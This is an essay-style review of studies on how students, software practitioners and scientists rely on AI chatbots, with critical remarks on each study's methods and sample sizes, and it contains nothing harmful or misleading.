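Some people use AI heavily despite having a low opinion of it. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for about an hour each. The students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering and talked about where they went for help. They trusted teaching assistants, who knew the subject and had seen where students struggle, but often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They expected AI to make things up and to be poor at maths, but used it a great deal because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would judge their questions.

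It can be reasonable for a student to ask a chatbot instead of a teaching assistant they trust more. Suppose a right answer is worth $10 to the student. The teaching assistant is right 95% of the time, but the student would pay $4 to avoid the wait and embarrassment, which leaves an average gain of $5.50. The chatbot is right 70% of the time, and the student would pay 50 cents to avoid the effort of using it, which leaves $6.50. Learning that the chatbot is right only 65% of the time wouldn't change the decision, because the chatbot is the better choice as long as its accuracy is above 60%. A faster or less embarrassing way to ask a person, such as an anonymous question board, could change it.

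Pal and colleagues conclude from eight interviews that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. Eight interviews can't establish this, and other evidence suggests that the two are related. In Yazan's experiment, people who thought the assistant more competent were more likely to follow it. In Pitts's study, students who had followed more of the chatbot's bad advice trusted it more afterwards (*r* = 0.44). Perhaps availability and embarrassment mostly determine whom students ask, while trust has more to do with whether they accept the answer. The interviews are about whom students ask, and the researchers heard students describe their reliance but didn't observe it.

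Software practitioners report a similar mix of caution and habitual use. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model Use* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 119 practitioners in 17 countries. Most said they would not put AI-written code into production without human review, but about half said they often or very often turned to a language model before consulting documentation or colleagues. Senior staff did this less than others.

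The researchers treat this preference as a sign of over-reliance. It could equally be appropriate reliance, if people ask the model first and then check its answers. The main loss may be that they learn less from colleagues.

More than half of the participants also reported often or very often having behaviours linked to addiction, such as feeling restless without a language model. But when asked to imagine a day without these tools, 45 wrote that their work would be slower or less efficient, and 35 expected little or no effect. De Souza Santos and colleagues therefore found little evidence of addiction. The difference between the ratings and the written answers suggests that the survey's other ratings may also exaggerate how much people depend on AI. About 38% of the participants had formal training in AI, but the survey wasn't designed to test whether such training changes reliance.

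### Four ways of relying on a chatbot

Asking how often people use AI doesn't distinguish a student who has a chatbot check a draft from one who has it write the essay. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university and classified each student by the kind of use they endorsed most strongly.

| Type | How the student uses AI | Share |
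|---|---|---|
| Strategic | For a definite purpose, checking what it produces | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | For limited jobs, such as rephrasing or summarising | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | To develop a text over several rounds of conversation | 30.4% |
| Dependent | To do the writing, with little checking | 4.5% |

The questionnaire did not clearly separate the instrumental from the dialogic students. Students reported little dependent use, but they may have been reluctant to admit to it.

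Students who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to be strategic. Hossain reports that each additional point on a seven-point literacy scale cut the odds of being dependent rather than strategic to about a tenth. This overstates the role of knowledge, because the literacy score averaged a knowledge scale and a scale of past experience with AI. The comparison held experience constant, so a one-point rise in the average required a two-point rise on the knowledge scale. Each point of knowledge therefore cut the odds to about a third.

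Among students with the same level of knowledge, those with broader experience of AI were less likely to be strategic. This may help explain the flood-barrier experiment's result, because people can become familiar with AI-related items by using AI widely as well as by understanding it.

The evidence is weak because only 17 students were dependent and the questions overlap. Students counted as more literate partly for saying they could detect errors in AI text, and as more strategic partly for saying they verified it. A student who likes to appear careful would score highly on both.

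Students' reliance on AI depended most on how useful they thought it was and how well they expected to do with it. Past experience with AI also predicted reliance, but overall AI literacy no longer did once Hossain controlled for that experience. A lesson about AI's faults might therefore change how students use it without making them use it less.

Strategic students reported the lowest writing quality, averaging 2.4 out of 7 compared with 5.2 for dependent students, but the questions asked whether they used AI to achieve good writing, so students who did most of the work themselves were bound to score low. Of the 361 students who answered an open question, 47 said they avoided AI on principle, and the scales recorded this as light strategic use. People may restrict their use of AI for ethical reasons unrelated to how well they understand it.

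### Scientists who trust their own checks

Many scientists write code for their research without formal training in programming. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) surveyed 199 researchers at an American university who programmed with language models, then interviewed 14 and examined logs of their chats. Most respondents used a separate chatbot instead of a tool built into their code editor. The interviewees often worked with programming languages and libraries they knew only slightly, and used the chatbot in place of documentation.

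The scientists most often checked the model's code by running it and looking at the result. Some asked the model to explain its code and accepted the explanation without consulting another source. The scientists were generally confident that they would catch errors, but the logs contained several cases where the model had introduced behaviour that the scientist didn't intend and that could have affected the research.

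People who check a program by looking at its result will notice if it crashes or draws an absurd graph, but they can easily miss that it dropped incomplete measurements without warning and drew a plausible graph from the rest. O'Brien cites an earlier study in which someone accepted a table of statistics because it had the right shape, although the numbers were wrong.

O'Brien suggests that people who misunderstand how the models work may be more likely to check code poorly. O'Brien describes an earlier experiment in which 120 programming students tended to think that the model looked up keywords by fixed rules. Someone who believes this might expect the code to come from a reliable store of tested examples and see little need to check it. Correcting the belief would give them a reason to look more closely, but to find the dropped measurements, they would still have to know what the code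 should do with incomplete data.
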